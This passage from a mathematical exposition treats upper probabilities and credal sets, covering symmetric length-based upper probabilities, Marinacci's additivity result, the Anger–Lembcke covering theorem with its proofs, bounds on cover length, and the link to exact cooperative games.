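never increases as u grows towards 1. Call it the *endpoint condition*, since the ratio is the slope of the line from (u, F(u)) to (1, 1). It also has a reading in terms of lower probabilities. An event of length t has lower value 1 − F(1 − t), so the endpoint condition means that the lower value per unit of length never decreases as events grow. By the origin condition, the upper value per unit of length never increases.

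To prove that every upper probability of this form satisfies the endpoint condition, let M be its credal set, let u < w < 1, and let A have length u. An event of length w that contains A also contains a share k = (w − u)/(1 − u) of the complement of A. Suppose that k = p/n. Cut the complement into n equal pieces, arrange them in a circle, and let Dᵢ consist of A, the i-th piece and the next p − 1 pieces. The events D₁, …, Dₙ have length w, and they cover A n times and the rest of the interval p times. For every μ in M,

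μ(D₁) + … + μ(Dₙ) = n·μ(A) + p·μ(Aᶜ) = p + (n − p)·μ(A).

The last step uses the fact that μ has total 1. The left side is at most n·F(w), and the supremum of the right side over M is p + (n − p)·F(u). Dividing by n gives

F(w) ≥ k + (1 − k)·F(u), or 1 − F(w) ≤ (1 − k)·(1 − F(u)).

Since 1 − k = (1 − w)/(1 − u), this is the endpoint condition. For irrational k, the result follows by approximating k from below, as before. The inequality that fails in the example above is the case u = 1/2, w = 3/4, n = 2 and p = 1.

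When F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, the origin and endpoint conditions together are also sufficient. Let A have length u strictly between 0 and 1, and define a measure μ with constant density a = F(u)/u on A and constant density b = (1 − F(u))/(1 − u) outside A. Then μ has total mass 1, and μ(A) = F(u). It remains to show that μ(B) ≤ F(w) for every event B, where w is the length of B. The origin condition and F(1) = 1 give F(u) ≥ u, so a ≥ 1 ≥ b.

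- If w ≤ u, the density is at most a everywhere, so μ(B) ≤ a·w = w·F(u)/u ≤ F(w) by the origin condition.
- If w ≥ u, the density is at least b everywhere, so μ(Bᶜ) ≥ b·(1 − w). The endpoint condition gives b·(1 − w) ≥ 1 − F(w), and therefore μ(B) ≤ F(w).

So μ lies in the core and gives A the value v(A). For events of length 1, the length measure works, because F(w) ≥ w for every w. The proof of the general theorem requires the Hahn-Banach theorem or a similar result, but in this case two numbers describe the measure.

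Wasserman and Kadane (1992) state the result geometrically in *Symmetric Upper Probabilities*. The region under the graph of F must be *star-shaped* with respect to both (0, 0) and (1, 1), meaning that the segment from either corner to any point of the region stays inside the region.

Every concave F with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1 satisfies both conditions, since the slopes of its chords decrease from left to right. For example, if F(u) = √u and A is an event of length 1/4, the measure in the proof has density 2 on A and 2/3 elsewhere, so it gives A its upper probability of 1/2. Lorentz also showed that the continuous, increasing, concave functions F are the ones that come from rearranging a single density. For √u, the density is 1/(2√x), and v(A) is the most mass that any rearrangement of it places on A.

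Concavity is not necessary, however. Let F(u) be the larger of min(2u, (1 + 2u)/3) and min(4u/3, 1). Both functions are concave, so each yields an upper probability, and their maximum yields the upper probability of the union of the two credal sets. But F takes the values 1/2, 2/3 and 1 at u = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so its graph bends upwards at u = 1/2. Averages of admissible functions are also admissible, so the admissible functions form a convex set. Kadane and Wasserman (1996), in *Symmetric, coherent, Choquet capacities*, determined its extreme points, the members that are not averages of other members.

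### One precise event makes every event precise

Wasserman and Kadane present these upper probabilities as generalisations of the uniform distribution and as a first step towards statistical models. Marinacci (1999), in *Upper probabilities and Additivity*, found that if all measures in the credal set agree on one event whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1, they agree on every event, which severely limits the use of these upper probabilities.

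For functions of length, the origin and endpoint conditions imply that if the measures agree on an event of length u, where 0 < u < 1, then every measure in the set is the length measure. The event's upper and lower probabilities are equal, so F(u) + F(1 − u) = 1. The origin condition gives F(t) ≥ t for every t, so F(u) = u. For t < u, the endpoint condition gives (1 − F(t))/(1 − t) ≥ 1, and hence F(t) ≤ t. For t > u, the origin condition gives F(t)/t ≤ 1. So F(t) = t everywhere, and upper probability equals length. The same reasoning rules out the repaired version of Lorentz's example, where F(1/2) = 1/2 but F(1/3) is also 1/2.

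Marinacci proved the result for countably additive measures and any reference measure that can take the place of length. The proof uses a theorem about when two measures must be equal, which Svistula later extended to finitely additive measures. *Range Convexity*, by Amarante, Liebrich and Munari, gives a much shorter proof of the extended theorem. This proof exchanges two small events of equal size inside a larger one, as in the argument above that only length lies in the core.

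Marinacci thinks the result casts doubt on this class as a model of imprecise beliefs, because people usually know some probabilities exactly. Decision theorists often add a coin or a roulette wheel with known probabilities to the state space, and every event that concerns only the coin or wheel is then precise. The bag of marbles also combines a precise event, red, with imprecise ones. A function of length can represent evidence that is the same for all events of equal length, but not a mixture of known and unknown probabilities.

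## The covering theorem and its proof

Both conditions on F came from covers of the interval. For the origin condition, the list covered only one event, p times. For the endpoint condition, it also covered everything outside that event, which brought the total mass of 1 into the inequality. Anger and Lembcke's theorem combines the two kinds of coverage in one inequality and drops the assumption that v depends only on length. Halpern and Pucella state it for real-valued functions on any algebra of events, finite or infinite, and give a proof they describe as essentially Anger and Lembcke's.

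### The statement

A list of events A₁, …, Aₘ, repeats allowed, is an *(n,k)-cover* of an event A if every point of Ω lies in at least k entries of the list and every point of A lies in at least n + k. Here n and k are whole numbers, and either may be 0.

**Theorem (Anger and Lembcke, 1985).** Let v assign a real number to every event in an algebra. There is a non-empty set of probability measures with upper probability v if and only if

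- v(∅) = 0,
- v(Ω) = 1, and
- k + n·v(A) ≤ v(A₁) + … + v(Aₘ) whenever A₁, …, Aₘ is an (n,k)-cover of A.

The third axiom is the *covering condition*. Halpern and Pucella illustrate the definition on Ω = {1, 2, 3} with the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2}, {2}. States 1 and 3 each lie in two of these events and state 2 lies in four, so the list is a (2,2)-cover of {2}. The corresponding inequality is

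2 + 2v({2}) ≤ v({1, 2}) + v({2, 3}) + v({1, 3}) + 2v({2}).

The v({2}) terms cancel, leaving the requirement that the values of v on the three pairs sum to at least 2, so this cover gives no constraint beyond the one from the three pairs alone.

The number k counts the layers that cover all of Ω, and n counts the extra layers over A. Every probability measure gives Ω probability 1, so the k full layers contribute the constant k to the inequality. The probability of A varies from measure to measure, so the n extra layers contribute n·v(A). The inequality gives a lower bound on the sum of the listed values when n = 0 and an upper bound on v(A) when n > 0.

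An example on four states shows both effects. *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (Martin, 2022) adapts it from a book by Huber and Ronchetti. The upper value of an event depends only on its size, and is X for one state, 0.5 for two and 1 for three. With states a, b, c and d, three covers are enough to settle the matter.

- The four single states cover Ω once, so 1 ≤ 4X.
- The pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} cover Ω once and {a} three times. They form a (2,1)-cover of {a}, so 1 + 2X ≤ 1.5.
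- The pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} form a (2,0)-cover of {a, b, c}, so twice the value of a triple is at most 1.5.

Together, the first two inequalities leave only X = 0.25. The third fails for every X, since the triples have value 1 and would have to be lowered to 0.75. The uniform measure is therefore the only upper probability that gives every pair 0.5. Martin considers X = 0.2, where the core is empty, and X = 0.5, where the core contains only the uniform measure. He thinks it "silly" to interpret the function as an upper probability when X = 0.5, though this is the only value at which it satisfies both simple inequalities. Subadditivity for {a} and {b, c} requires X ≥ 0.5, and the covering-pair inequality for {a, b} and {a, c, d} requires X ≤ 0.5.

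### Which axioms are independent

Short lists give the basic properties of upper probabilities. If A is a subset of B, then B alone is a (1,0)-cover of A, so v(A) ≤ v(B). Together with the first two axioms, this implies that every value lies between 0 and 1. Any event and its complement form a (0,1)-cover, so v(A) + v(Aᶜ) ≥ 1, and the lower probability 1 − v(Aᶜ) is therefore at most v(A). The two simple inequalities come from a (1,0)-cover of A ∪ B and a (1,1)-cover of C ∩ D.

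Halpern and Pucella point out that v(∅) = 0 is redundant, but their argument proves only that v(∅) ≥ 0. They use the list Ω, ∅, which covers Ω once, to conclude that v(∅) + v(Ω) = 1. The covering condition gives only v(∅) + v(Ω) ≥ 1, which implies v(∅) ≥ 0 because v(Ω) = 1. The reverse inequality follows from the list that contains only ∅. This list vacuously covers ∅ twice, since ∅ has no states. It is therefore a (2,0)-cover of ∅, so 2v(∅) ≤ v(∅), and hence v(∅) ≤ 0.

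The axiom v(∅) = 0 is redundant only if the covering condition admits covers of ∅. Consider the function that gives every event the value 1, including ∅. It satisfies the covering condition for every non-empty A, because a state in A lies in at least n + k of the listed events, so the list has at least n + k members and k + n ≤ m. If the condition excludes covers of ∅, v(∅) = 0 therefore has to remain an axiom.

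The second axiom is not redundant. Since Ω alone is a (0,1)-cover, the covering condition does give v(Ω) ≥ 1, but it supplies no upper limit. Let μ be a probability measure and let v = 2μ. For any (n,k)-cover of A,

k + n·2μ(A) ≤ 2(k + n·μ(A)) ≤ 2μ(A₁) + … + 2μ(Aₘ),

so v satisfies the covering condition although v(Ω) = 2. In the 2001 conference version of their paper, Halpern and Pucella considered only functions with values between 0 and 1. For such functions, v(Ω) ≥ 1 already means v(Ω) = 1, and the covering condition characterises upper probabilities on its own.

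Halpern's later restatement for lower probabilities uses only *exact* covers, in which every state of A lies in exactly n + k listed events and every other state in exactly k. The inequality turns round:

L(A₁) + … + L(Aₘ) ≤ k + n·L(A),

and L(Ω) = 1 is the only other axiom. Here the restriction to values between 0 and 1 does real work. On two states, let v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1 and v({1}) = v({2}) = 5. An exact cover of {1} that uses {1} p times and {2} q times yields, after cancellation, q ≤ q·v({1}) + q·v({2}), which is true. The same holds for covers of {2}, so no exact cover detects the absurd value 5. The general definition catches it at once, since Ω covers {1} and therefore v({1}) ≤ v(Ω) = 1. If the values do lie between 0 and 1, exact covers are enough. For A inside B, the events B and (B ∩ Aᶜ)ᶜ form an exact (1,1)-cover of A, which gives

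1 + v(A) ≤ v(B) + v((B ∩ Aᶜ)ᶜ) ≤ v(B) + 1.

So v is monotone, and trimming any cover down to an exact one only lowers the right side of its inequality.

### Necessity

Let v be the upper probability of M, let μ be a measure in M, and let A₁, …, Aₘ be an (n,k)-cover of A. The listed events and A divide Ω into finitely many pieces, such that each event either contains a piece entirely or misses it. The sum μ(A₁) + … + μ(Aₘ) counts the probability of a piece once for every listed event that contains it. That is at least k times everywhere and at least n + k times inside A. Therefore

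k + n·μ(A) ≤ μ(A₁) + … + μ(Aₘ) ≤ v(A₁) + … + v(Aₘ).

The right end does not depend on μ, so the inequality still holds when we take the supremum of μ(A) over M. The first two axioms hold because every measure gives ∅ probability 0 and Ω probability 1.

### Sufficiency: a functional built from v

Now suppose only that v satisfies the axioms. For each event A, we need a probability measure that is at most v on every event and equal to v(A) on A. A set containing one such measure for each event has upper probability v.

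We work with functions instead of events because functions can be added and scaled. The *indicator* I(A) is the function that is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and a *simple function* is a finite sum of real multiples of indicators. Simple functions form a vector space. Suppose Λ is a linear function on this space that is non-negative on every indicator and maps the constant function 1 to 1. Then μ(B) = Λ(I(B)) defines a probability measure, because I(B ∪ C) = I(B) + I(C) when B and C are disjoint. We therefore look for a suitable Λ.

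For a simple function h, let p(h) be the infimum of

b₁v(B₁) + … + bᵣv(Bᵣ) − c

over all choices of events B₁, …, Bᵣ and non-negative real numbers b₁, …, bᵣ and c for which b₁I(B₁) + … + bᵣI(Bᵣ) − c is at least h in every state. If v(B) is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when B occurs, p(h) is the lowest net cost of tickets that cover a liability of h, with c as a loan to be repaid.

The combined possibility measure on three states, which is not an upper probability, shows what the constant c does. It assigns 0.7 to {1, 3} and 0.5 to both {2, 3} and {3}. Since I({1, 3}) + I({2, 3}) − 1 = I({3}), we have p(I({3})) ≤ 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, which is the value {3} should have had instead of 0.5.

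For a function that satisfies the covering condition, no such undercutting is possible, and this is the main step of the proof:

p(I(A)) = v(A) for every event A.

The left side is at most v(A), because A itself with weight 1 is one of the permitted choices. To show that it is no smaller, take any permitted choice for h = I(A), and suppose first that the weights and c are rational. Multiply by a common denominator n, so that mᵢ = n·bᵢ and k = n·c are whole numbers. The condition on the choice becomes

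m₁I(B₁) + … + mᵣI(Bᵣ) ≥ k + n·I(A).

So the list in which each Bᵢ appears mᵢ times is an (n,k)-cover of A. The covering condition gives k + n·v(A) ≤ m₁v(B₁) + … + mᵣv(Bᵣ), and dividing by n shows that the cost of the choice is at least v(A). If some of the numbers are irrational, we round each bᵢ up and c down to nearby rationals. The rounded choice is still permitted, and its cost can be made as close to the original as we like.

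The functional p has four more properties, and the proof uses all of them.

- It is *increasing*: if h ≤ h′, every choice permitted for h′ is also permitted for h, so p(h) ≤ p(h′).
- It is *sublinear*, meaning that p(h + h′) ≤ p(h) + p(h′) and p(th) = t·p(h) for t > 0. Adding a choice for h to a choice for h′ gives a choice for h + h′, and multiplying all the numbers in a choice by t gives a choice for th.
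- It is finite. Some choice is always available, so p(h) is never +∞. For the other direction, p(0) = p(I(∅)) = v(∅) = 0, so 0 ≤ p(h) + p(−h), and p(h) cannot be −∞ because p(−h) is not +∞. Halpern and Pucella's proof omits this check.
- It satisfies p(−I(B)) ≤ 0 for every event B, and p(−1) ≤ −1. For the second inequality, choose c = 1 and give every event weight 0.

### Sufficiency: a measure that reaches v(A)

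Fix an event A. Define Λ(t·I(A)) = t·v(A) on the multiples of I(A). Then Λ(t·I(A)) ≤ p(t·I(A)), with equality when t ≥ 0. For negative t, sublinearity gives 0 = p(0) ≤ p(I(A)) + p(−I(A)), so p(−I(A)) ≥ −v(A), and scaling extends this to all negative multiples.

The Hahn-Banach theorem says that a linear function on part of a vector space that is at most p there extends to a linear function on the whole space that is still at most p. The extension proceeds one dimension at a time. Suppose Λ is already defined on a subspace S, and h lies outside it. A value x for Λ(h) is acceptable if

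Λ(g) − p(g − h) ≤ x ≤ p(g′ + h) − Λ(g′) for all g and g′ in S.

Such an x exists because no left side exceeds any right side:

Λ(g) + Λ(g′) = Λ(g + g′) ≤ p(g + g′) ≤ p(g − h) + p(g′ + h).

On a finite algebra, the process stops after finitely many steps. On an infinite algebra, the theorem relies on a form of the axiom of choice to complete the process.

The four-state envelope shows why p has to guide the steps. The three-state construction failed there by putting 1/4 on c. The Hahn-Banach construction also begins with 3/8 on a. The measures in the core that do this put between 0 and 1/8 on b, and if we choose 1/8, the remaining ones put between 0 and 1/8 on c. Any choice in that range leads to a measure in the core, such as (3/8, 1/8, 1/8, 3/8). The range depends on the choices already made and on every bound still to come, whereas the earlier construction used only v({a, b, c}) − v({a,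 b}) to set the mass on c.

Once Λ is defined on all simple functions, let μ(B) = Λ(I(B)). For every event B, −μ(B) = Λ(−I(B)) ≤ p(−I(B)) ≤ 0, so μ is non-negative. Its total is 1, because μ(Ω) ≤ p(1) = v(Ω) = 1 and −μ(Ω) = Λ(−1) ≤ p(−1) ≤ −1. Also, μ(B) ≤ p(I(B)) = v(B) for every B, and μ(A) = v(A) by construction.

Repeating this construction for each event in the algebra gives a set M of measures. For any event B, no measure in M gives B more than v(B), and the measure constructed for B gives it exactly v(B). So v is the upper probability of M, which proves the theorem, and every supremum is a maximum. The measures are finitely additive, but on an infinite space the argument does not guarantee that they are countably additive.

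Lorentz's proof for multiply subadditive functions also bounded a linear function by a sublinear one built from v. The main addition here is the constant c. Without it, p(−1) need not be as low as −1, and the totals of the additive functions could fall below 1, as they did in the example where F rose to 3/4, stayed there and then rose to 1. The proof uses the axiom v(Ω) = 1 only to show that the totals are at most 1. If we drop this axiom and keep the covering condition, the same proof shows that v is a supremum of non-negative additive functions whose totals are at least 1, a class that includes 2μ.

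The functional p is useful even when v fails the covering condition. If v(Ω) = 1 and the core of v is not empty, p is still finite, and the same extension argument, started from p(I(A)) instead of v(A), produces a measure in the core that gives A the value p(I(A)). No measure in the core can give A more, so p(I(A)) is the upper envelope of the core. Replacing every v(A) by p(I(A)) therefore turns v into an upper probability with the smallest possible reductions. For the function w, which gave {a, b, c} the value 3/4 + ε, putting weight 1/2 on each of the three pairs lowers that value to 3/4. Walley's 1991 book gives the same construction in terms of betting, under the name *natural extension*, and Halpern and Pucella note the correspondence.

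### The finite case as linear programming

On a finite space with all subsets as events, a standard theorem about optimisation can replace Hahn-Banach. A *linear programme* asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. To find the largest probability that a measure in the core can give A, write xₛ for the probability of state s and

- maximise the sum of xₛ over the states in A,
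- subject to xₛ ≥ 0 for every s, a total of 1, and, for every event B, a sum over the states in B of at most v(B).

Every linear programme has a *dual*, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint of the original and asks for the best bound that the multipliers can prove. Here the dual gives each event B a weight b_B ≥ 0 and has one further number c, which belongs to the constraint that the total is 1. It reads:

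- minimise the sum of b_B·v(B) over all events, minus c,
- subject to the condition that the weights of the events containing a state add up to at least c, and to at least 1 + c if the state is in A.

This is the definition of p(I(A)), written out for a finite space, except that c may be negative in the dual. Allowing negative c does not change the optimal value, because adding |c| to the weight of Ω instead has the same effect on the constraints and the objective.

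The easy half of duality theory is that no feasible value of the maximum problem exceeds any feasible value of the minimum problem. Here its proof is the same as the proof of necessity, which adds up the bounds on the events with the given weights. The hard half, strong duality, is that the two optimal values are equal whenever the maximum problem has a feasible solution. So if the core is not empty, the largest probability of A in the core equals p(I(A)), and it equals v(A) exactly when no weighted cover of A has a value below v(A). If the core is empty, the minimum problem has no lower bound, because putting weight 1 on A is always feasible. Then some (0,k)-cover has values that total less than k, as the four single states do in Martin's example with X = 0.2.

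Duality also supplies short certificates. To convince someone that {a, b, c} can have at most 3/4 under the bounds in w, give the three pairs weight 1/2 each. To convince them that 3/4 is possible, exhibit the uniform measure. Martin's function at X = 0.5 works in the same way. Weight 1/2 on each of {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}, with c = 1/2, proves the bound

(1/2)(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) − 1/2 = 1/4

for {a}, and the uniform measure attains it. Whenever a measure and a set of weights match in this way, every event with positive weight must have exactly its maximum probability under the measure, and every state that the weights cover more than necessary must have probability 0. Otherwise the two values would differ.

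In the dual problem, v appears only in the quantity to minimise, so the set of permitted weights is the same for every function on the same space. The constraints have coefficients 0, 1 and −1, so the corners of this set have rational coordinates, and a finite minimum always occurs at a corner. Whole-number covers therefore detect every failure on a finite space, even if v takes irrational values, without the rounding step in the general proof. On an infinite algebra the programme has infinitely many constraints, and the finite theorem no longer implies that the two optimal values are equal, which is why the general proof needs Hahn-Banach.

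### Earlier theorems and the use of expectations

Anger and Lembcke published their result in a measure theory paper on infinitely subadditive capacities. Several people had already characterised upper probabilities in other ways. Besides Lorentz's theorem of 1952, Halpern and Pucella list Peter Williams's *Indeterminate Probabilities* (1976), Peter Huber's German article on capacities from the same year and his 1981 book *Robust Statistics*, Gerhard Wolf's doctoral dissertation at Zurich (1977) and Robin Giles's *Foundations for a Theory of Possibility* (1982). In the conference version of their paper, they call all of these and Anger and Lembcke's theorem equivalent "in spirit". Walley's 1991 book added another characterisation. Most of these theorems start from expectations instead of the probabilities of events.

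A *gamble* is a bounded function that gives a payoff in each state. The *upper expectation* E(f) of a gamble f is the supremum of its expected value over the measures in the credal set, so the upper probability of A is E(I(A)). For expectations, a short list of axioms replaces all the covers. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives three for lower expectations on any vector space of gambles, which Walley calls lower previsions. Turned round for upper expectations, they are:

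- E(f) ≤ sup f,
- E(tf) = t·E(f) for t > 0,
- E(f + g) ≤ E(f) + E(g).

Martin's version for finite spaces replaces the first two by monotonicity and the rule E(af + b) = a·E(f) + b for a ≥ 0 and any real b. The two lists are equivalent on the space of all gambles. For instance, the original list implies monotonicity, because if f ≤ g, then E(f) ≤ E(g) + E(f − g) ≤ E(g) + sup(f − g) ≤ E(g).

The proof that these axioms are sufficient is the second half of the proof above. The function E is already sublinear, so it can take the place of p, and we don't need to construct p or check that it agrees with the given numbers. We set Λ(tf) = t·E(f) for one gamble f and extend Λ to all gambles by Hahn-Banach. The first axiom ensures that Λ is non-negative on non-negative gambles and that Λ(1) = 1, so Λ defines a measure.

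For events, that check is the whole difficulty, because the sum of two indicators is usually not an indicator. Subadditivity on gambles applies to I({a, b}) + I({a, c}) + I({b, c}), which equals 2·I({a, b, c}), but the corresponding axiom for events has nothing to say about the sum. The covering condition makes up for what is missing. If E satisfies the three axioms and A₁, …, Aₘ is an (n,k)-cover of A, then

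k + n·E(I(A)) = E(k + n·I(A)) ≤ E(I(A₁) + … + I(Aₘ)) ≤ E(I(A₁)) + … + E(I(Aₘ)).

So every covering inequality follows from three short rules, once those rules can be applied to functions that are not indicators. Conversely, if v satisfies the covering condition and v(Ω) = 1, then some E satisfying the rules agrees with v on events. The functional p is the largest such E, since the rules imply that E(h) is at most each of the values whose infimum is p(h).

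When a list of prices covers only some gambles, the three rules no longer suffice, because the sum of two listed gambles may not be on the list. Walley's general definition of coherence then takes a form much closer to the theorem for events. Miranda states it for lower previsions. For upper ones, it requires that, for all listed gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₘ and every whole number n ≥ 0,

sup { [E(f₁) − f₁] + … + [E(fₘ) − fₘ] − n[E(f₀) − f₀] } ≥ 0,

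where the supremum runs over the states. Put fᵢ = I(Aᵢ) and f₀ = I(A), and let k be the smallest value of I(A₁) + … + I(Aₘ) − n·I(A) in any state. The condition becomes

v(A₁) + … + v(Aₘ) − n·v(A) ≥ k.

If k ≥ 0, the list is an (n,k)-cover of A and this is its covering inequality. If k is negative, adding |k| copies of Ω to the list raises both sides by |k|, since v(Ω) = 1, and turns the inequality into one for an (n,0)-cover. Coherence and the covering condition are therefore equivalent on an algebra of events. Martin's lecture gives the version with arbitrary non-negative weights in place of whole numbers. Halpern and Pucella note in a footnote that Walley's approach also defines upper probabilities on collections of events that are not algebras, requiring only a set of measures whose suprema match the given numbers.

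The three shorter axioms apply to an upper expectation, which assigns a value to every gamble, whereas a function on the events of a four-state space has only 16 values, two of them fixed in advance. An upper expectation also contains more information, because credal sets with the same upper probabilities can have different upper expectations. The three axioms cannot be applied directly to the 16 numbers to check whether they are the upper probabilities of some set of measures. Anger and Lembcke's version suited Halpern and Pucella, who wanted axioms for a formal language whose terms are the upper probabilities of events, because it uses only those probabilities.

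## How many covering inequalities are needed

The covering condition ranges over lists of events, and a list may repeat an event any number of times. Even a space with two states a and b therefore has infinitely many covers, although here they all say the same thing. A list with i copies of {a} and j copies of {b}, where i ≥ j, covers Ω exactly j times and {a} exactly i times. Its inequality is

j + (i − j)·v({a}) ≤ i·v({a}) + j·v({b}),

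which simplifies to j ≤ j·(v({a}) + v({b})). So the single inequality v({a}) + v({b}) ≥ 1 implies all of them.

Halpern and Pucella point out that Anger and Lembcke's theorem does not limit the length of the lists on a larger finite space. They prove separately that there are constants B₀, B₁, B₂, … such that a function v on the events of an N-state space is an upper probability if and only if v(∅) = 0, v(Ω) = 1 and v satisfies the covering inequality for every (n,k)-cover in which n, k and the number of listed events are at most B_N.

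### Splitting covers into smaller covers

The proof first trims each cover to an exact one by going through the list in order and deleting a state from an event whenever the earlier events already cover that state k times, or n + k times if it belongs to A. If v is monotone, the inequality for the trimmed list implies the original one. Monotonicity comes from lists with one event and is among the finitely many inequalities in the theorem.

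An exact cover of A may also split into two shorter exact covers of A. If the parts are an (n₁,k₁)-cover and an (n₂,k₂)-cover, adding their inequalities gives the inequality for the whole list. For example, the list {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3}, {2}, {2} from the previous section splits into the three pairs and two copies of {2}, and each copy adds only v({2}) ≤ v({2}). So only covers that cannot be split matter, and it remains to show that there are finitely many of them.

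Halpern and Pucella represent a list by a vector with 2^N coordinates, one for each event, which count how often the event occurs. They use *Dickson's lemma*, by which every infinite sequence of vectors of natural numbers has an infinite subsequence in which no coordinate ever decreases. One can prove the lemma by choosing a subsequence in which the first coordinate never decreases, then a subsequence of that one for the second coordinate, and so on. If there were infinitely many unsplittable covers of A, one would therefore be part of another. Removing the shorter list from the longer one should split the longer one, a contradiction.

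The last step has a gap, because what remains may not be a cover of the required kind. On the states a, b, c and d, take the list

{a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c, d}, {b, c, d},

which covers every state three times. It is an exact (0,3)-cover of A = {b, c, d}. The single event {b, c, d} is an exact (1,0)-cover of A, but if we remove one copy, the other four events cover a three times and the states of A only twice. Nor does any other split work. A part that covers b, c and d equally often must contain all three pairs or none of them, so one of the two parts always consists only of copies of {b, c, d}.

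Adding n to the vector as another coordinate closes the gap. Dickson's lemma then gives two unsplittable covers, one inside the other, for which n does not decrease from the shorter to the longer. The number k cannot decrease either, since the longer list contains every event of the shorter one. Removing the shorter cover from the longer therefore leaves an exact cover, and the contradiction holds. The events A = ∅ and A = Ω need no separate treatment, because v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1 turn their inequalities into ones with n = 0.

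So there is a number B′_N that n and k never exceed in an unsplittable cover. Each state then lies in at most 2B′_N of the listed events. Since there are N states and no listed event needs to be empty, the list needs at most 2N·B′_N events, which Halpern and Pucella take as B_N. Their proof gives no value for B_N, because Dickson's lemma shows that the set of unsplittable covers is finite but doesn't bound its size. They remark that they could try to find a bound but don't need one.

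### An explicit bound

Linear algebra gives a bound if we let covers split into fractional parts. Fix an event A other than ∅ and Ω. Let each non-empty event B have weight x_B ≥ 0, and let n and k be non-negative real numbers. For an exact cover, these unknowns satisfy one equation for each state s: the weights of the events containing s add up to n + k if s is in A, and to k otherwise.

Sums and non-negative multiples of solutions are also solutions, so the solutions form a cone. The covering inequality is Σ x_B·v(B) − n·v(A) − k ≥ 0. A solution is *extreme* if it is not the sum of two solutions with different proportions. Every solution is a sum of extreme ones, and the left side of the inequality is linear in the unknowns, so it is enough to check the inequality for the extreme solutions.

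An extreme solution has at most N + 1 non-zero unknowns. To see this, write the N equations as a matrix with one column for each unknown. If a solution z has more than N + 1 non-zero unknowns, their columns satisfy at least two independent linear relations, so at least one relation d is not a multiple of z. For a small enough ε > 0, both z + εd and z − εd are solutions, and z is their average, so z is not extreme. At least one of n and k is non-zero unless every weight is 0, so an extreme cover uses at most N different events.

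The columns that remain satisfy only one relation, up to scaling. By Cramer's rule, its coefficients are the determinants that we get by leaving out one column at a time, together with any surplus rows. The column of x_B consists of zeros and ones, marking the states in B, and the columns of n and k do too, apart from a minus sign. So we can scale every extreme solution to make all its weights, and n and k, determinants of matrices of zeros and ones with at most N rows. Hadamard's inequality says that such a determinant is at most

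(N + 1)^((N+1)/2) / 2^N.

For four states this bound is about 3.49, and determinants of such matrices are whole numbers, so no event needs to appear more than three times.

We can do slightly better. If k > 0 and the column left out belongs to an event, the matrix still contains the column of k, which consists only of ones. Take the other columns that have a 1 in the first row and exchange their zeros and ones. This changes the determinant at most in sign, and the first row now has a single non-zero entry, so the determinant equals one with N − 1 rows. If k = 0, no listed event contains a state outside A, so the whole cover lies inside an event with at most N − 1 states. In both cases the weight of an event is at most

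N^(N/2) / 2^(N−1),

which allows at most two copies of an event on four states and one on three. The list of five events above shows that two copies can occur, and also that k can reach 3.

An extreme cover has at most N different events, so the length of the list is at most N times the integer part of this bound. This product is a possible value for B_N, and it equals 3 for three states, 8 for four and 15 for five. The numbers n and k need no separate bound, because each state of A lies in n + k of the events, so n + k is at most the length of the list.

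Trimming also requires monotonicity, which the inequalities for exact covers do not imply on their own. Adding the N inequalities v(Ω∖{s}) ≤ 1, one for each state s, is enough. Monotonicity then follows by applying the earlier argument for exact covers one state at a time: if B leaves out s and at least one other state, the events Ω∖{s} and B ∪ {s} form an exact (1,1)-cover of B.

### The complete list for three states

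From here on, write v(ab) for v({a, b}), and similarly for other events. On the states a, b and c, a function with v(∅) = 0 and v(Ω) = 1 is an upper probability exactly when it satisfies nine inequalities:

- v(ab) ≤ v(a) + v(b), v(ac) ≤ v(a) + v(c) and v(bc) ≤ v(b) + v(c);
- v(ab) + v(ac) ≥ 1 + v(a), v(ab) + v(bc) ≥ 1 + v(b) and v(ac) + v(bc) ≥ 1 + v(c);
- v(ab) ≤ 1, v(ac) ≤ 1 and v(bc) ≤ 1.

The earlier construction for the three-state case used the simple inequalities and values between 0 and 1, all of which follow from the list. Since v(ab) ≤ v(a) + v(b), the inequality v(ab) + v(bc) ≥ 1 + v(b) gives v(a) + v(bc) ≥ 1, which is subadditivity for an event and its complement. Because v(bc) ≤ 1, this also gives v(a) ≥ 0. Also, v(ab) ≥ 1 + v(a) − v(ac) ≥ v(a), so a single state never has a larger value than a pair that contains it.

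The last three inequalities are needed because without them the list admits negative probabilities. For example, let v be additive with v(a) = v(b) = 0.55 and v(c) = −0.1. Its total is 1, and additivity makes the first six inequalities hold with equality. Only v(ab) ≤ 1 fails, since v(ab) = 1.1.

The three pairs cover Ω twice, and 2 ≤ v(ab) + v(ac) + v(bc) is an extreme inequality in the sense of the cone argument. It is missing from the list because it follows from v(ab) + v(bc) ≥ 1 + v(b) and v(b) + v(ac) ≥ 1. The cone argument treats one event A at a time, so it can keep an inequality about A that follows from inequalities about other events. Finding a shortest list requires considering the inequalities for all events together.

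### Exact games

Game theorists had been studying the same inequalities in another form. In a coalitional game m, a group S of players can secure the amount m(S) by itself, and an *allocation* divides the total m(N) among the players, where N here is the group of all players. The *core* is the set of allocations that give every group S at least m(S), so that no group gains by leaving. The game is *balanced* if its core is not empty. It is *exact* if, for every group S, some allocation in the core gives S exactly m(S). David Schmeidler introduced exact games in 1972.

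To translate, let the states be the players and let L(A) = 1 − v(Aᶜ) be the game. A probability measure is at least L on every event exactly when it is at most v on every event, so the two definitions of the core agree. Kratochvíl and Studený (2017), in *Implementation of linear core-based criterion for testing extreme exact games*, call the non-negative exact games with total 1 coherent lower probabilities. Studený and Kratochvíl (2017), in *Criterion for testing extreme exact games*, extend this correspondence to related classes.

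| Game | Lower probability |
|---|---|
| balanced | avoids sure loss (some measure lies above it) |
| exact | coherent |
| supermodular, or convex | 2-monotone |

For a fixed number of players, the exact games form a cone with finitely many flat sides, called *facets*. Each facet corresponds to one inequality that does not follow from the others, so the shortest list of inequalities has one per facet. Kroupa and Studený report 1, 6, 44 and 280 facets for two, three, four and five players. For five players, they processed the output of Quaeghebeur's computation for lower probabilities. If inequalities that differ only in the names of the players are counted once, the numbers are 1, 2, 6 and 16.

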